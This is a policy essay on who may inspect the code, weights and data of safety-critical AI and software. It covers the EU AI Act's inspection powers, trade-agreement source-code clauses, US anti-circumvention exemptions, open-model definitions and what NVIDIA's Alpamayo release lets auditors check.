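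Courts have also limited the protection code gets as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because of what the program could do. The free-speech argument therefore protects publishing code much better than it protects a business built around the code. comma.ai now sells the device people run openpilot on, so it has less protection than it did in 2016.

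A carmaker that publishes its code for auditors gains no such protection from liability, because it is still selling the car. Publishing the code shouldn't add much liability either. The new EU directive similarly treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### What inspectors may see under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act relies mainly on confidential inspection. Margoni and King (2026) write in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". *Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires regulators and assessors to protect trade secrets, including source code.

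Access depends on whether the product is already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body can examine the training, validation and test data before sale where its work requires this. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can get the trained model and its relevant parameters only if it needs them to judge compliance and has exhausted all other reasonable means. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the wording from before this year's amendments, applies the same rules to medical devices that count as high-risk AI.

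After a system is sold, national authorities can get the documents and data sets they need. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can get the source code only if it is necessary to assess compliance and checks based on the maker's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Making code a last resort is risky because a maker's account can look complete and still be wrong, as Barr said of one of Toyota's answers to NASA. An authority that believed such an account might never see grounds to ask for the code. A determined authority could argue that tests and documents are insufficient from the start, because no practical number of tests can rule out a rare, fatal failure in a guard. That reading of the condition is reasonable, but makers will probably contest it.

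| System | Who gets access under the AI Act | What they can see | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk medical device, before sale | Notified body | Documents and data, then the trained model as a last resort | Requirements apply from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk medical device, after sale | National authority | Documents and data, then source code as a last resort | Requirements apply from 2 August 2028 |
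| Car or aircraft | Nobody, under these provisions | Depends on vehicle or aviation law | AI Act requirements do not apply directly |
| General-purpose model | European Commission and its experts | Can include code, weights and internal access | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the requirements for high-risk AI in products until August 2028, and for other high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The inspection provisions have applied since August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, but an inspector can't test a device against requirements that aren't yet in force. Devices already on sale by August 2028 will generally be exempt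 from the requirements unless their makers significantly change the design.

These rules may stop applying to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the EU's medical-device laws the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. Unless the device laws include equivalent powers, inspectors could lose the power to access the trained model before they have ever used that power.

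The original text of the Act, as kept by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, applies only a few articles to cars and aircraft, and none of them gives access to code or weights. The Omnibus moved industrial machinery into the same group. The Commission must now write AI requirements for machinery into the separate machinery safety law, and take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Separately, the EU strengthened its vehicle-approval law in 2018, after the Volkswagen scandal, and authorities can now demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.

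The European Commission has much wider powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced ones since 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 92* page, it can evaluate a model if the information it already has is insufficient or if it is investigating risks on a European scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

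That last power would also be useful for auditing life-critical products, because a maker that can watch an auditor's tests can learn to pass them. It is odd that a chatbot can be inspected more thoroughly than a pacemaker. The rules also require the Commission to check whether an outside expert has had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

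Governments can also restrict their own access by treaty. The EU's trade agreement with Britain limits when either side can demand source code, though one exception lets a regulator ask for code to enforce a law that protects public safety. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reports that in April 2021, soon after the EU signed the agreement, the European Commission's trade department asked for the draft AI Act to drop a reference to "full" source code access and to allow access only for checking whether a high-risk system complied.

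Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is a similar clause. It generally bars governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) notes an exception for regulators and courts in a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against leaks. The countries are reviewing the agreement, but ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026) found no legally effective change to its digital rules by 18 October.

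A repeat of NASA's work on Toyota would fit that exception easily. A law requiring every foreign pacemaker maker to submit its code before sale would be harder to defend, because that is the kind of condition the clause forbids. But the exception also mentions inspections and examinations, so a government could argue that it was examining each device individually.

Campaigners don't think exceptions like these are enough. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital-rights groups, warns that even with the exceptions, the clauses could severely limit the EU's ability to audit AI and other software, and that the exceptions don't allow for rules legislators may want later. *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the exceptions in that agreement, which is in force according to the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) page. The Blavatnik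 School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that regulators need source code for essential checks on AI, and proposes rewriting the clauses instead of dropping them.

Rewriting the clauses seems the better course, since they have a legitimate purpose. Without them, a government could use a supposed safety check to pass a foreign company's code to a local rival. An explicit exception for safety approval, with penalties for leaks, would deal with both problems.

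Governments haven't settled on a common approach. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, and the 2024 text has no such clause. But *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), by CCIA, an association of technology companies, still tracks source-code disclosure as a subject in recent American trade deals.

It is also unclear whether these clauses cover weights. The UK Government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, from Britain's agreement with India, defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". That describes the program that runs a neural network fairly well, but the weights are a file of several million numbers, which is not obviously a sequence of steps or source code. A government might therefore be free to demand the weights, which nobody can read, but have to justify a request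 for the program's readable code.

### When American researchers may break the locks

Someone who buys a car or a pacemaker programmer can try to extract its software without asking the maker. But in the United States, a 1998 copyright law generally forbids even a device's owner to bypass the digital locks on its software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current ones last until October 2027.

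Patients, including Sandler and Radcliffe, asked for an exemption that covered medical devices, and the Librarian of Congress granted it in 2015. The current exemption for security research lets people bypass the locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, including cars and medical devices, to look for security flaws in good faith, as long as they work in a way that avoids harming anyone. Other exemptions let patients read the data from their own implants and people repair vehicles and medical devices. In 2024 the Librarian added one for vehicle owners who want their car's operating data.

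These exemptions lift only the ban on breaking digital locks. The maker doesn't have to help, and the researcher usually gets compiled code and weights, not source code. Contracts and computer-crime laws may still apply. The security exemption lets a researcher look for a way to hijack a car's brakes, but it may not cover a study of whether the car's model overlooks cyclists at night, since that isn't clearly a search for a security flaw.

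In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks so they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office found that the researchers' main problem was companies closing their accounts or enforcing terms of service, which the exemption would not fix. The Office was probably right about the law, but the refusal left the researchers without protection. They would need a rule that stops companies from punishing good-faith testing.

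### What counts as an open model

The word "open" can mislead people about how much they can check. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published as version 1.0 in October 2024, exempts data that developers can't share. Supporters of this exemption had medicine particularly in mind. A hospital can't publish its patients' scans, so a stricter rule would make it almost impossible to call many medical models open source, however much else their developers released.

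Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, which Sandler now leads, think the exemption weakens the meaning of open source because people can't fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The Free Software Foundation's position is more useful for auditing. It would not call a model released without its data free software, but it accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. An auditor could still examine those records confidentially, and the public would know that it couldn't repeat the check.

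The Open Source Initiative objects when companies call partial releases open source. Its best-known target is Meta's Llama family of language models. The Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the accompanying policy forbids using the models to operate transport technology or heavy machinery. Llama's weights are easy to download, but a carmaker that used them to drive a car would break the terms. The open-source label also has legal value, because the AI Act exempts some open-source general-purpose models from part of its documentation requirements.

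NVIDIA's first Alpamayo model, released in December 2025, shows what a fairly generous release allows. The model has about 10 billion parameters. It takes video from a car's cameras and produces a path and a written explanation of its decision.

| Part | Released? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, at first only for non-commercial use | How the model handles scenes of their own choosing, and which small changes make it fail |
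| Code that runs the model | Yes | How it prepares images and turns the output into a path |
| Simulator | Yes | Whether an early mistake leads to a crash a few seconds later |
| Driving data | About 1,700 hours, while training used about 80,000 | What the sample contains, but not what the rest leaves out |
| Everything needed to repeat the training | No | Nothing about whether the published weights came from the stated process |
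| A finished car's fallback and control software | No | Nothing about what happens when the model is wrong |

Auditors can also test the model's written explanations. They can show the model a cyclist, see whether the explanation mentions the cyclist, and check whether the path leaves enough room. A good match between the explanation and the path would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the model chose the path for the stated reason.

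The original licence would have kept Alpamayo from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source even if NVIDIA had released everything else. NVIDIA allowed commercial use of Alpamayo 2 Super, but a more permissive licence does not by itself give auditors anything new to examine.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap for safety. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car with two driving systems. Alpamayo drives when a safety evaluator is confident in it, and otherwise a conventional system takes over. Huang called the conventional system fully traceable. The Alpamayo release included neither that system nor the evaluator, although they are probably the parts that outsiders could check most thoroughly.
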